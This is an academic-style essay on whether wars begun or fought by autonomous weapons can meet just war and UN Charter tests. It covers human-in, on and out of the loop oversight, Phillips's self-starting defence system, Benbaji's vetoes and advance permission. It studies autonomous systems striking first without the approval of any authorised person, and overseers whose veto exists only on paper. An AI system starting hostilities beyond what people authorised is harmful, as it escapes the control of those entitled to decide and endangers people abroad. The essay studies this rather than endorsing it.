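# Human oversight of autonomous weapons and the criteria for going to war

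## The tests for going to war and the ways a person can oversee a weapon

Just war theory concerns when a political community may morally go to war and how it may fight. International law covers much of the same ground, chiefly through the United Nations Charter on the resort to force and the Geneva Conventions on conduct. Both developed on the assumption that rulers decide on wars and soldiers fight them. Autonomous weapons cast doubt on that assumption because, once activated, they can select and attack targets without a person's approval. Most debate about them concerns their behaviour in battle, such as whether they can tell civilians from soldiers. Fewer scholars ask whether a war that such weapons begin, or that people fight with them, can pass the tests for going to war.

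*The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. A state at peace has left a defence system running. One part of the system sifts intelligence about armed groups abroad, and another part can attack them. The system finds evidence of an imminent attack that crosses a preset threshold of credibility, assesses that diplomacy cannot deal with it, and strikes first. It may notify the human side of the military, but people have little time to respond and could not change its course if they did. To make the case as favourable as possible, Phillips assumes that the threat is real, the machines keep civilian casualties to a minimum, and nobody on the state's own side is in danger, and then asks, "Who went to war here?"

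The government switched the system on, but it knew nothing about this group or this strike. Somebody set the threshold, perhaps years earlier. A single strike may not yet be a war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* (2005) defines war as an actual, intentional and widespread armed conflict between political communities, which rules out gang fights and perhaps also one raid on one armed group. But raids can grow into wars, and under that definition somebody must have intended the war. Phillips concludes that such a war lacks proper authority, one of the just war tradition's six tests.

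### Two bodies of rules

The just war tradition separates *jus ad bellum*, the moral and legal criteria for resorting to war, from *jus in bello*, the rules for conduct once a war has begun. The legal form of *jus in bello* is international humanitarian law (IHL). A soldier who spares civilians and treats prisoners decently complies with *jus in bello* even if his army is waging a criminal war of aggression, and a defender who deliberately shells a hospital violates it, however just the cause.

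In *jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives practical reasons for keeping the law on going to war separate from the law on conduct in war. It is often hard to establish which state broke the UN Charter, and each side will call itself the victim. If protection depended on the answer, the law that protects prisoners and the wounded could not work. Those people also need protection whichever side they belong to. The sharp separation is fairly recent, since the two Latin terms became common only about a decade after the Second World War. Revisionist philosophers, most influentially Jeff McMahan, reject it as a matter of morality. They argue that soldiers who fight for a wrongful cause can do wrong even if they follow the rules on how to fight.

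Weapons are normally judged under *jus in bello*. In *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) note that objecting to a weapon on *ad bellum* grounds is odd on the traditional view, because whether a lawful authority began the war doesn't depend on which weapons its army uses. They take the appearance of such objections as a sign of how disruptive autonomous weapons may be, but they reject the ones they examine. Phillips's wording can mislead because it often treats IHL as governing the start of wars as well as their conduct, whereas the law on starting wars is mainly in the UN Charter.

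### The six criteria

Blanchard and Taddeo use four *ad bellum* criteria. The usual list has six, which Roff (2015) goes through in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* as part of an argument about robotic self-defence.

- Just cause: the war must aim to avert the right kind of injury. Kuwait had a just cause for resisting Iraq's invasion in 1990. A state that wants its neighbour's oilfield has none.
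- Right intention: a state must fight for the cause it announces. Roff's example is a state that faces a genuine threat but fights with an eye to annexing the aggressor's territory.
- Proper authority: only a body entitled to act for a political community may begin a war. Medieval writers gave this power to princes, and today it belongs to sovereign states. A general who bombards the country next door without orders fails the test, however good the general's reasons.
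- Last resort: war may begin only when no less violent means has a reasonable chance of success. If arbitration would probably settle a border dispute, an invasion to settle it fails.
- Probability of success: fighting must have a reasonable prospect of achieving the just cause. A tiny state that sends its police against a great power's army to recover a lost island will get people killed for nothing.
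- Proportionality: the harm that the whole war will cause must not outweigh the relevant good it will do. Ten thousand deaths to recover an uninhabited rock would be out of all proportion.

The word "relevant" matters in the last of these. Roff and Phillips both follow the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who counts only goods connected with the just cause in favour of a war, but every foreseeable harm against it. Lifting a country out of a depression as a side effect would therefore not help justify a war, but wrecking the world economy would count against it.

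*Jus in bello* also has a proportionality rule. It applies to a single attack and compares the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage, whereas the *ad bellum* criterion compares the entire war with not fighting it. Every attack in a war could therefore be proportionate even if the war itself was disproportionate from the start.

Philosophers disagree about whether a just war must meet every criterion on the list. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text addresses the rules primarily to heads of state, who set armies in motion, and requires a state to meet all six. The encyclopedia's current entry, *War*, treats only last resort (which it calls necessity) and proportionality as strictly necessary. The other criteria matter as factors in judging those two. Fighting without authorisation is then a further wrong that counts against the war, but a bad enough alternative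 could outweigh it. In the opening case, if proper authority is a condition that every just war must meet, the strike is impermissible because a machine can't supply that authority. If authority is one consideration among several, somebody has to weigh them, and a strike that really did prevent a massacre might be permissible.

### The rules in the Charter

The legal test is shorter. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows force in two situations.

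One exception to the ban on force is self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of a state to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. States must immediately report to the Council what they do in self-defence. It is disputed how grave an attack has to be and whether the loss of an unmanned machine can ever qualify. State practice is the best guide to both questions.

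The other is authorisation by the Security Council, the fifteen-member body to which the Charter gives primary responsibility for peace. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can impose measures short of force, such as an economic embargo, under Article 41. If it considers that these would be inadequate or have proved so, it can take military action under Article 42. Such a decision needs nine votes, including those of the five permanent members, so any one of the five can veto it.

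Several of the moral criteria have counterparts in the UN Charter. An armed attack serves as just cause. Last resort appears in the step from embargo to force and in Article 33, which requires the parties to a dangerous dispute to try negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means first. Authority lies with states and the Security Council. The Charter does not mention right intention, the odds of winning or proportionality, although the International Court of Justice has held that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate.

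Morality and law differ most visibly over humanitarian intervention. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the standard modern statement of the traditional view, would permit a war to stop "crimes that shock the moral conscience of mankind". The Charter has no such exception, so a state that intervenes after a permanent member vetoes the rescue breaks the law on its ordinary reading. The law can also permit a war that some moral theories struggle to justify. If an invader would take a country without killing anyone unless people resisted, Article 51 still lets the victim fight. Some philosophers who derive national defence from each citizen's right to protect their own life find that hard to justify, because lives are in danger only if the victim fights back.

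Law and morality also differ on authority. A dictatorship has the same legal right of self-defence as a democracy. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, what matters morally is whether the political community has authorised its government to fight, so democracies have somewhat wider rights of war.

Timing matters most for a machine that strikes first. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry accepts that war could in principle be a last resort, morally, before the enemy has fired a shot, but argues that the law should stay restrictive because governments almost always overestimate what force will achieve. Lawyers disagree about whether the phrase "if an armed attack occurs" allows a response to an imminent attack. Phillips's system could be lawful only if it does. Its government would also have to report the use of force to the Security Council immediately, having only just learned of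 it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Definitions still share a common core. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) uses the US Department of Defense definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch and two other campaigning organisations, gives a similar definition, in which the weapon selects and engages targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. The person who activates the weapon may therefore not know which target it will hit, or when, or where, as *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains.

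The Pentagon's definition does not require a robot's body or artificial intelligence. Some scholars define autonomous weapons more narrowly. Roff has in mind weapons that learn and adapt to their surroundings, and Blanchard and Taddeo require a system that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. A decades-old naval gun with a radar and a few fixed rules can meet the Pentagon's definition but not theirs, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether autonomous weapons are new. Governments have not settled the matter by treaty. In November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, ended a review conference in Geneva with two more years of talks planned but no mandate to negotiate binding rules.

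Human oversight of a weapon is usually described by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the weapon finds a target and fires.

A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot act until that person approves the engagement. A familiar example is the remotely piloted armed drone. Software may help find the target, but a human chain of command decides whom to strike and when, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above.

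A person is on the loop when the weapon acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Many warships carry a close-in gun as a last defence against missiles. Its crew can put it into an automatic mode, in which it detects and fires at incoming objects that match preset values for properties such as speed and altitude. A sailor at the console can stop it if there is time. The Pentagon counts this gun as an autonomous weapon because its definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override.

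"Out of the loop" means that nobody can approve or stop the engagement. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013 that no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. By November 2026 Amnesty International, one of the partners in the Human Rights Watch statement, was citing growing reports of autonomous weapons in testing and deployment. It is hard to tell how many of these run without any supervision, because public information often does not establish what role people played in a particular attack. Knowing which weapon was used does not settle the question either. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, can run automatically or with an operator stepping in, so the same launcher may be supervised differently at different times.

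### Three decisions, and two ways to deploy

"Human oversight" sounds like one thing, but at least three decisions might be under a person's control.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Rules that apply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| To resort to force | A government or the Security Council | *Jus ad bellum*, the UN Charter | A cabinet resolves to repel an invasion |
| To launch an attack | A military commander | *Jus in bello* | A commander sends armed drones against a supply depot |
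| To engage a target | An operator, or the weapon | *Jus in bello* | A drone, or its pilot, fires on one truck |

The language of loops describes the bottom row. People can be entirely out of the loop there and still control the two decisions above it. Schmitt and Thurnher make this point when they argue that even a fully autonomous weapon always involves humans, since somebody has to program it and somebody has to decide to use it in a particular place. Their argument partly answers the charge that nobody is responsible for a battlefield strike. It is a much weaker answer to Phillips's case, in which the person who switched the system on had no war in mind. Having a person in the loop at the bottom also doesn't guarantee human control at the top, because a sailor who can veto a gun's fire has no authority to take the country to war.

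Official statements shift between different kinds of oversight. According to a Bloomberg story in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine is about the future and the response is about the present. But the promise about critical decisions means little until someone lists which decisions are critical.

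Nuclear weapons are the exception, because governments have made promises about the top row. *Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) lists several. The United States has pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that decisions on nuclear use should stay under human control. For other weapons, Erskine and Miller find that international talks have dealt almost entirely with conduct on the battlefield, and have only recently begun to touch on machines that might start a war or advise on starting one. Their examples of how a machine could start a war are less clear-cut than Phillips's. Autonomous submarines or aircraft from two countries might react to each other and escalate, or software might answer a cyber attack with a counterattack that amounts to a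 use of force.

In an endnote, Phillips distinguishes two kinds of deployment, crediting the distinction to the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh. In deployment (a), people have already begun a war, and their forces release autonomous weapons to carry out a particular objective. In deployment (b), the weapons are in place before any war, with no particular objective, and may themselves start hostilities by determining whom to fight, when, where and how. Phillips gives the example of a system tasked with determining when to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a surprise attack.

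Deployment (b) covers a wide range. It includes a ship on a peacetime patrol with its close-in gun in automatic mode, because the gun might fire the first shot of a conflict. This is a modest case, since the gun fires at something already flying towards the ship. Similarly, an Iron Dome interceptor that destroys a rocket in the air need not hit anything on the other side's territory. Phillips's system, by contrast, seeks out people abroad and kills them for what they are about to do. A government could reasonably accept automatic interception in peacetime but refuse to automate the counterstrike, and an argument against the counterstrike does not apply to the gun.

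Much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons and *jus ad bellum* depends on which deployment a writer means. Roff's argument is about deployment (a), in which an aggressor threatens a state and the state's leaders consider whether to defend it with robots alone. The leaders plainly make the decision, and Roff worries about how their choice of weapon affects the chances of peace afterwards. The fear that robot armies make war too easy for politicians to resist is also about leaders who choose. The problem of authority arises in deployment (b), where there may be no such choice. The assurance that cabinets will go on deciding when to fight does not solve this problem, because in Phillips's case the cabinet made its last decision when it left the system on.

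## The view that a war begun by a machine lacks proper authority

Phillips designs the case of the self-starting defence system so that the only possible fault in the strike is how it began. The machines capture the people they do not have to kill. The rest of the military then catches up, takes charge of the prisoners and sets up a local occupation so that it can meet the next threat with less bloodshed. If something is still wrong with this war, the problem is not its cause or its targeting.

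Phillips argues that when a machine begins a war, nobody entitled to start the war has done so. Phillips reasons that without the will of the state, one cannot say that the state decided to go to war, so the war is both unjust and unlawful. Better sensors would not help, because a truly autonomous weapon cannot, in principle, be a legitimate authority.

The argument works only against deployment (b), in which the weapons themselves can start the war. Phillips words the conclusion to cover every weapon that finds, tracks and engages targets on its own, but if a cabinet has already gone to war when its army releases such a weapon, the cabinet has supplied the authority.

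A government that knows nothing of a strike may still have willed it in a looser sense, as someone who sets a mousetrap wills the death of a mouse they never see. Whether this is enough to meet the authority criterion depends on the criterion's purpose.

### Who may veto a war

Phillips takes an answer from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, who asks in *Legitimate Authority in War* (2015) why it should matter who fights if the cause is good and force is necessary. Benbaji separates the groups involved in a typical war. A government and its army fight in the name of one group (Political Society), for the good of another (Beneficiary), and with the money and at the risk of a third (Bearer). In a war of national defence, all three are usually the same people. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, the allies fought in the name of the United Nations, the Kuwaitis or their rulers benefited, and a much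 smaller group than the UN's membership bore the expense and risk. On Benbaji's account, a war has proper authority only if each of these groups can veto it.

He defends the vetoes of beneficiaries and bearers with an idea from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. Raz holds that an authority is normally justified if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. Two siblings quarrelling over an inheritance, who know they are both biased, do well to hire an arbitrator and accept the verdict, since reopening the merits afterwards would defeat the purpose of hiring one. Political leaders are also biased, because a successful war can bring them fame and power at little personal risk. The people a war is meant to help are better judges of what that help is worth to them, and the people who bear its burdens will usually prefer any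 decent peaceful alternative. A veto from either group is therefore a sign that the war lacks a just cause or is unnecessary, and leaders should treat it as final rather than weigh it against their own view of the war's merits.

The political society's veto has a different basis, which is fairness. Benbaji assumes that citizens have no special insight into whether a war fought in their name is just. He illustrates their claim with two parties who disagree about how to spend a fund that will vanish if they do nothing. By their own estimates, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 2. A procedure that gives each an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 to each in advance, and deadlock is worth 0. Both have reason to accept the procedure, but it is useless unless the loser respects the result. A leader who takes citizens to war without giving them a say breaks an arrangement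 of this kind, even if the war is just.

Phillips appeals to the vetoes that the political society and the beneficiaries hold over going to war. When a machine begins a war, neither the state that switched it on nor the people it protects can stop the strike. Phillips infers that wars begun by machines will tend to be unjust, because they lack a check on just cause.

Benbaji's account does not support that inference for the political society. The society's veto is a matter of fairness, so excluding citizens makes the decision wrongful but does not make the war more likely to be unjust. Phillips could have made only the simpler objection that nobody consulted the citizens.

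The inference is stronger for beneficiaries, but Benbaji himself holds that a veto has no authority when the people who cast it are radically uninformed. In Phillips's ideal case, only the machine has processed the data, which no human could have got through. If the government had polled its citizens that morning, they would have seen no threat and wrongly said no, because they lacked the knowledge that gives their veto its value. Benbaji's reason for distrusting leaders is that they think of their legacies, and since a machine has no legacy to consider, that reason applies only to the people who set its threshold.

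All this assumes that the threat is real. Actual systems will sometimes report threats that do not exist. When that happens, the public could be a useful check by recognizing that the evidence is weak, as long as someone showed it the evidence in time.

### The veto of those who bear the cost

Phillips does not discuss the bearers, although machines affect their veto most. Bearers supply a war's resources and take on its risks. A robot army does not eliminate this group, because taxpayers still own the army and have to replace its losses. But Benbaji thinks bearers restrain their leaders because war burdens them so heavily that they would accept almost any tolerable peace instead. If they lose only some equipment in a strike, they keep their veto but lose most of their motive to use it. A leader can then infer very little from their silence about whether the war is necessary.

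Benbaji partly anticipates this. He grants that a government can satisfy the bearers by shifting the risk onto third parties, so he claims only that their veto tends to prevent unnecessary wars. His example is Kosovo, where President Clinton was willing to intervene from the air but not with ground troops. If the bearers will not tolerate deaths among their own soldiers, they will allow only a war that protects those soldiers as far as possible, which puts enemy civilians and the people the war is meant to rescue in more danger. An army of machines is the extreme case, because the bearers have nothing to object to and their veto therefore protects nobody outside the country.

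The risk of retaliation supports Phillips's argument. The armed group's allies might attack the home country's cities, and citizens who had no chance to object to the war would then suffer heavily, even if it seemed to place no burden on them at first. Opinion research would have to establish how far the public relaxes when no soldiers are at risk.

### Permission given in advance

An obvious reply to Phillips is that the state authorised the strike when it installed the system. It did not foresee this group or this day, but people who act for others often have authority to deal with things that nobody foresaw. Phillips rejects this reply on the odd ground that supporters of these weapons want them to fight in the name of justice, not to carry out a nation's political will, and so cannot appeal to the nation's permission. That may answer supporters of this kind, but a defence ministry that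 only wants its border watched at night can still make the reply.

A better objection is that, on Benbaji's account, citizens should have a part in the decision to fight *this* war, and a vote for a defence system years earlier only approves a policy. But governments have long authorised people in advance to use force. Leys (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, opens with the example of the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American warships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew had been out of contact with Soviet command for two days and took the charges for an attack. They had prior authorisation to fire nuclear torpedoes without asking the Kremlin. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe that the Americans were attacking the submarine, so he did not think that firing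 would be self-defence. He refused his consent, which blocked the launch under Soviet protocols.

Moscow had delegated its authority as completely as any government that leaves a machine on guard, but its standing order still required the consent of someone on the spot, who could ask whether the order fitted the facts. Arkhipov's refusal suggests that permission in advance is tolerable partly because somebody can decline to use it. It doesn't prove that a machine would have fired, since a machine might have recognised that the charges were practice ones.

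Advance permission also varies in how much it leaves the machine to decide. An order to shoot down anything that flies at a particular ship leaves it little, because the government has in effect already decided every such case. An order to kill anyone abroad who is about to attack the country leaves it to decide nearly everything that a cabinet would want to discuss. Phillips's argument is weak against the first order but strong against the second.

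One of Benbaji's examples falls between a war begun by a cabinet and one begun by a machine. A general sees that a neighbouring state is about to attack, but his political leaders do not believe it, so he strikes first and hides this from them. Benbaji holds that the general violates the authority requirement even if he saves thousands of lives, because the chain of command is his society's accepted way of settling such disagreements. Phillips's machine compares fairly well with the general because it disobeys nobody, but the citizens had no more say in its strike than in his.

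Permission to attack can also end while a weapon is out of contact. Leys gives the example of a mine that can identify a submarine and release a torpedo at it. If a weapon like this loses contact with its commanders and the two sides then agree a ceasefire, it may attack a ship in peacetime. In 1815 the British and American armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them. A government that gives permission in advance needs a way to withdraw it, or at least a date on which the weapon shuts itself off.

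Permission to start a war must also come from someone entitled to give it. In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that automating the response to very fast attacks, such as hypersonic missile strikes, may amount to delegating the decision to start a war. She adds that whether a leader may do this can be a complicated legal question. In the United States, where Congress has the constitutional power to block a president's war, a president who installed such a system might be giving away a decision that belonged partly to Congress.

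If the decisive choices are made early, moral scrutiny has to begin then. Regan and Davidovic discuss what states owe one another while preparing for war, and cite Harry van der Linden's view that states must prepare in ways that minimise the risk of an unjust resort to force. By that standard, a government that set the threshold carelessly would have done wrong even if its system never fired.

### The state's responsibility for the strike

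Phillips mentions the articles on state responsibility as a legal precedent for permission in advance. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed them in 2001. Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's own act, and organs include any person or entity with that status under the state's internal law. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Article 9 covers people who exercise governmental functions when the official authorities are absent or have failed to act.

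Article 4 probably settles Phillips's case, because an army is an organ of the state and the weapon is part of the army's equipment. Nobody has to decide whether a machine is an "entity". Under Article 7, the state can't excuse itself by saying that the system did something its owners never wanted. Article 9 is a poor fit because it deals with people who step in when government has broken down, and in Phillips's case the officials are still in office but don't know what is happening.

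Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, answers Phillips's question in legal terms. She argues that if the weapon's conduct is attributable to the state, the strike counts as expressing the state's intention to start the conflict, and the state takes on all its duties under *jus in bello*. She would excuse the state only for a fatal mistake or an unforeseen collapse of the system that supplies the weapon with data.

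So, legally, the state went to war. This matters to the people attacked, who need someone to hold responsible. But it does not answer Phillips's objection, because being responsible for an act is different from having had the right to order it. If a general bombards a neighbouring country without orders, his state is responsible under Article 7 even though it never authorised him. If attributing the act to the state were enough for proper authority, every war started by a general without orders would have proper authority.

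### Self-defence set up beforehand

Kleczkowska thinks a response that people programmed in advance can be lawful self-defence, provided that they programmed the weapon properly and activated it in the right circumstances. In her view, people control the weapon when they develop it, when they write its goals and its library of targets, and when they decide to switch it on. What the weapon does afterwards follows from those choices, and she does not think the legality of the use of force depends on a person's involvement after activation. She also objects to the usual statement that autonomous weapons "select" their targets, because she thinks they detect things that match criteria somebody has already chosen.

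Kleczkowska considers automatic missile defence indisputably legal. Once an enemy has launched a missile, the armed attack has begun even though nothing has landed, so an interceptor that fires by itself is responding to an attack in progress.

Other responses are harder to program because self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. A response is necessary if peaceful means would not stop the attack, and it must also be prompt and have no purpose except defence. It is proportionate if its scale and nature are reasonable in relation to the attack, with some allowance for what it takes to end the attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered a mine, laid by an unidentified party, that had badly damaged an American warship without sinking it. The court said that destroying two Iranian frigates, along with other vessels and aircraft, could not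 be a proportionate response. A designer could program a limit on the size of a response, but it would be much harder to program a way of telling who laid the mine or whether a diplomatic protest would have been enough.

Kleczkowska concludes that autonomous weapons are certain to satisfy necessity and proportionality only in the limited number of situations their designers foresaw. In other situations, the two tests may require experience and moral judgement that machines may never have. This fits awkwardly with her claim that human involvement during operation does not determine legality. If the designers did not foresee a situation and nobody is watching when it arises, nobody has judged whether force was necessary. The two claims are compatible only if proper activation includes confining the weapon to situations its designers could foresee. A ship's gun in open sea may meet that condition,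 but it is hard to see how Phillips's worldwide system could.

Phillips's system also strikes before any attack has occurred. Lawyers who accept such strikes usually apply a formula that the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster devised in the 1840s after the *Caroline* incident. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This seems to favour automation, since it describes a moment when people have no time to think. The state still has to prove afterwards that it faced such a moment, and the court in *Oil Platforms* called the requirement of necessity strict and objective. Leys expects autonomous weapons to push the law further towards objective tests, because it may be impossible to tell how an AI reached its decision. He also points out that a strike can destroy the evidence that might have justified it. Israel's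 Harpy drone, for example, finds an enemy radar and dives into it, so the evidence is lost unless another unit recorded the same signals.

Leys believes that with the right rules autonomous weapons could improve compliance with *jus ad bellum* in a crisis, but Kleczkowska would not allow their use in first strikes at all. Before using one to strike first, a state would have to decide what counts as a threat, what data the system should examine and how it should conclude that force is the last resort. Lawyers disagree on the answers even for human decision-makers. She thinks it highly unlikely that any state would let a machine strike first on its own assessment, and more plausible that a machine would assess the threat and a person would authorise the strike.

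Her advice would also rule out the strike in Phillips's case, but she objects because the rules are vague and the weapons unpredictable. If lawyers agreed on the rules and engineers built a predictable system, that would answer most of her objection. Phillips's objection would remain because the government would still have had no part in the decision.

### Whether it matters who decides

MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that the rule of law requires people to automate the law as far as they can. The purpose of law is for everyone to live by impartial rules, but the humans who apply it are biased, weak-willed and prone to tiredness. Programmers can work without hurry while others check their work for bias, and the resulting machine will not panic or take revenge. The machine does not need to master all of morality, since human institutions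 already divide the labour. Legislators make laws, police officers make arrests and commanders-in-chief decide on war, and nobody expects any of them to do the others' jobs.

MacIntosh imagines a "WebGeneral" that would ask platoon leaders how important a target is and what risks soldiers and civilians would face, then approve or refuse the mission. He thinks it would be easier to build than a robot soldier, which must recognise objects on a real battlefield. When critics say this takes control away from people, he replies that control by morality matters more. Phillips provides the most attractive example for this side, remarking that a sufficiently competent machine, free of human influence, would hardly have started the Iraq War.

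Being good at a decision does not entitle anyone to make it, which is a difficulty for MacIntosh's claim that moral labour goes to those most competent at each part. A law professor who would reach better verdicts than the local judge still can't sentence anybody. Benbaji relies on the same point when he compares war with legal cases, which only courts may decide, and driving licences, which only certain officials may issue.

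MacIntosh's own distinction between two conceptions of law raises another difficulty. On the rote conception, law is the literal application of clear rules, while on the deliberation conception it is a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules mean. Machines are better suited to rote law, such as parking enforcement, but "imminent" and "last resort" are far more ambiguous than parking rules. MacIntosh answers that several readings of a rule are often defensible, and that a machine could pick one at random, find the precedents that support it and still produce law that people could live with. That might be acceptable in a contract dispute, but if one defensible reading of "imminent" points to war and another to peace, the machine would be deciding at random whether to fight.

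A government with a right to fight in self-defence also has no duty to do so. It may hold back because the enemy regime is close to collapse, or because it thinks a hostage deal matters more. A machine built to enforce the law would have no reason to hold back unless someone had thought of that reason beforehand. MacIntosh accepts something close to this. He says that understanding the law includes knowing when to break it, and that a machine that obeyed the law blindly would not fully understand what law is. He thinks a machine could participate fully in law and morality only if it could set its own ends and care about achieving them.

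The political philosopher Cécile Fabre reaches a similar conclusion about authority without relying on any confidence in machines. According to Benbaji, she finds it unreasonable to say that America's part in the Second World War would have been unjust if Roosevelt had entered it without the approval of Congress or the public. She concludes that a war can be just even if the state, or the individual acting alone, lacks the consent of the people on whose behalf they fight. *Legitimate authority and the ethics of war* reports that many theorists share her doubts about the authority criterion, but suggests that their scepticism may be too hasty. If Fabre is right and Phillips's strike meets every other test, the lack of authority would not make it unjust.

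Benbaji concedes that Roosevelt's war could have been just without approval, but maintains that Roosevelt would still have acted wrongly, because he would have left the people in whose name he fought out of the decision. This reasoning gives a more precise verdict on Phillips's case than Phillips's own. It implies that the strike might be just in its cause and effects, but that the state would still have done wrong by letting it begin this way. Fabre's argument has a gap when extended to machines. Her lone individual lacks permission, but has a purpose and can decide not to go ahead. A machine may have neither a purpose nor that ability, and at least one of the remaining criteria seems to require a purpose.

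### Which criteria need someone to decide

Just cause is mostly a matter of fact, such as whether an armed group is about to attack, and a machine can be right about that. People have to decide which injuries are serious enough to justify war, but they can do so in advance.

Probability of success is a forecast, and a machine might well make it better than a cabinet full of optimists.

Judging proportionality is also partly a matter of forecasting. A system could estimate deaths on each side, but someone has to decide how much a death counts against a given gain in security. Blanchard and Taddeo stress how difficult the calculation is. The calculation also depends on decisions that people have yet to make. In Phillips's case, the army occupies the area after the strike, and the war's total harm depends heavily on how long the army stays.

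Phillips lets the system assess last resort by forecasting whether diplomacy would work. But governments can create alternatives that did not exist an hour earlier by issuing a warning, offering a concession or asking a third country to mediate. If a system predicts that diplomacy will fail and doesn't tell the diplomats, it is partly predicting the effect of not telling them. Last resort therefore requires someone who has the chance to try something else, even if a person doesn't make the assessment.

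Right intention requires an agent, because only something with aims can fight for the cause it announces. A machine cannot have a hidden motive, such as seizing a neighbour's oilfield, which removes one common way of failing the test. But its owners can have such a motive, and they could act on it by setting a lower threshold for attacking armed groups near a pipeline. If the people who set up the system sincerely meant it for defence, their general purpose may carry over to the strike, but nobody had a purpose for this particular war.

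Proper authority, like right intention, requires an agent, and that agent must have the standing to act for a community. Dropping the authority criterion, as Fabre proposes, would not make a war begun by a machine fully acceptable, because the problem with right intention would remain.

Keeping a person on the loop can solve both problems only if that person has time to act. Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, repeats a scenario from a *New York Times* blog in which Estonian and Russian border patrols each have an armed robot with them. An Estonian soldier trips and fires his rifle by accident, and the Russian robot reacts instantly. A Russian officer holding a stop button would have had a formal veto, but the exchange could have been over before they understood what the noise was. The officer's superiors may have accepted this risk when they deployed the robot,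 but that is again permission in advance, and the button adds nothing to it. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making Policy Report* (2025) puts the displacement of human judgement first among the complications that AI brings to decisions on the use of force, and links it to unintended escalation.

The table shows how these points apply to a strike that would start a war, assuming that any overseer is attentive and understands what the system is doing. Whether that assumption holds is a separate question.

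| Design | Proper authority | Last resort | Right intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Present if the person who approves may commit the state to war, or asks someone who may. A console operator's approval is not enough. | The person can withhold approval while others try diplomacy. | Someone has a purpose for this strike, whether good or bad. |
| On the loop, with time to intervene | Weaker, because the state commits itself by failing to object. The overseer still needs the right standing. | The person can stop the strike if they know of an alternative. | Letting the strike go ahead can express a purpose. |
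| On the loop, with no time to intervene | Only the permission given in advance. The veto exists on paper. | Only the alternatives that the designers foresaw. | Only the general purpose for which people set up the system. |
| Out of the loop | Only the permission given in advance. | Only the alternatives that the designers foresaw. | Only the general purpose for which people set up the system. |

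## The view that fighting with autonomous weapons makes even self-defence disproportionate

A cabinet that decides for itself to repel an invasion has dealt with the problem of authority, whatever weapons its army then uses. But Roff argues that even in the clearest case of self-defence, a state that plans to fight with autonomous weapons alone can't meet the criterion of *ad bellum* proportionality, because using them will make peace harder to reach and lead other countries to arm themselves.

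### Hurka's uneven scale

Roff builds on Hurka's rule, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), that all of a war's foreseeable harms count, but only some of its goods. For example, speeding up the development of nuclear power or pleasing soldiers who are tired of training does nothing to justify the killing, but holding back science or causing pain to the soldiers who fight does count against the war.

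Once a state has a sufficient reason to fight, Hurka lets it also count as benefits some aims that could not have justified a war by themselves, such as disarming the aggressor and deterring others. The Falkland Islands were remote and had few inhabitants when Argentina invaded them in 1982, and Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, suggests that deterrence may have done more than the islands themselves to make Britain's response proportionate. A state that could repel an invasion without losing anybody might deter the next one very effectively, so on Hurka's rules autonomous weapons can add to the benefits of a defensive war as well as to its harms.

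Hurka also treats the probability of success as part of proportionality, since a war with little chance of achieving anything causes harm for too little expected good. Phillips remarks that Roff merges these two criteria, but Roff is only following Hurka in this.

### A defender with no soldiers at risk

In Roff's case, State A threatens the territory or sovereignty of State D without any justification. A thereby forfeits its right not to be harmed, and D may use necessary and proportionate force against it. D would send only autonomous weapons. Roff deliberately leaves out soldiers because they may defend their own lives when under fire, which would add a second justification to the defence of the state. D's choice then seems easy, since it can either capitulate or fight without losing any of its own people, with most of the harm falling on the aggressor.

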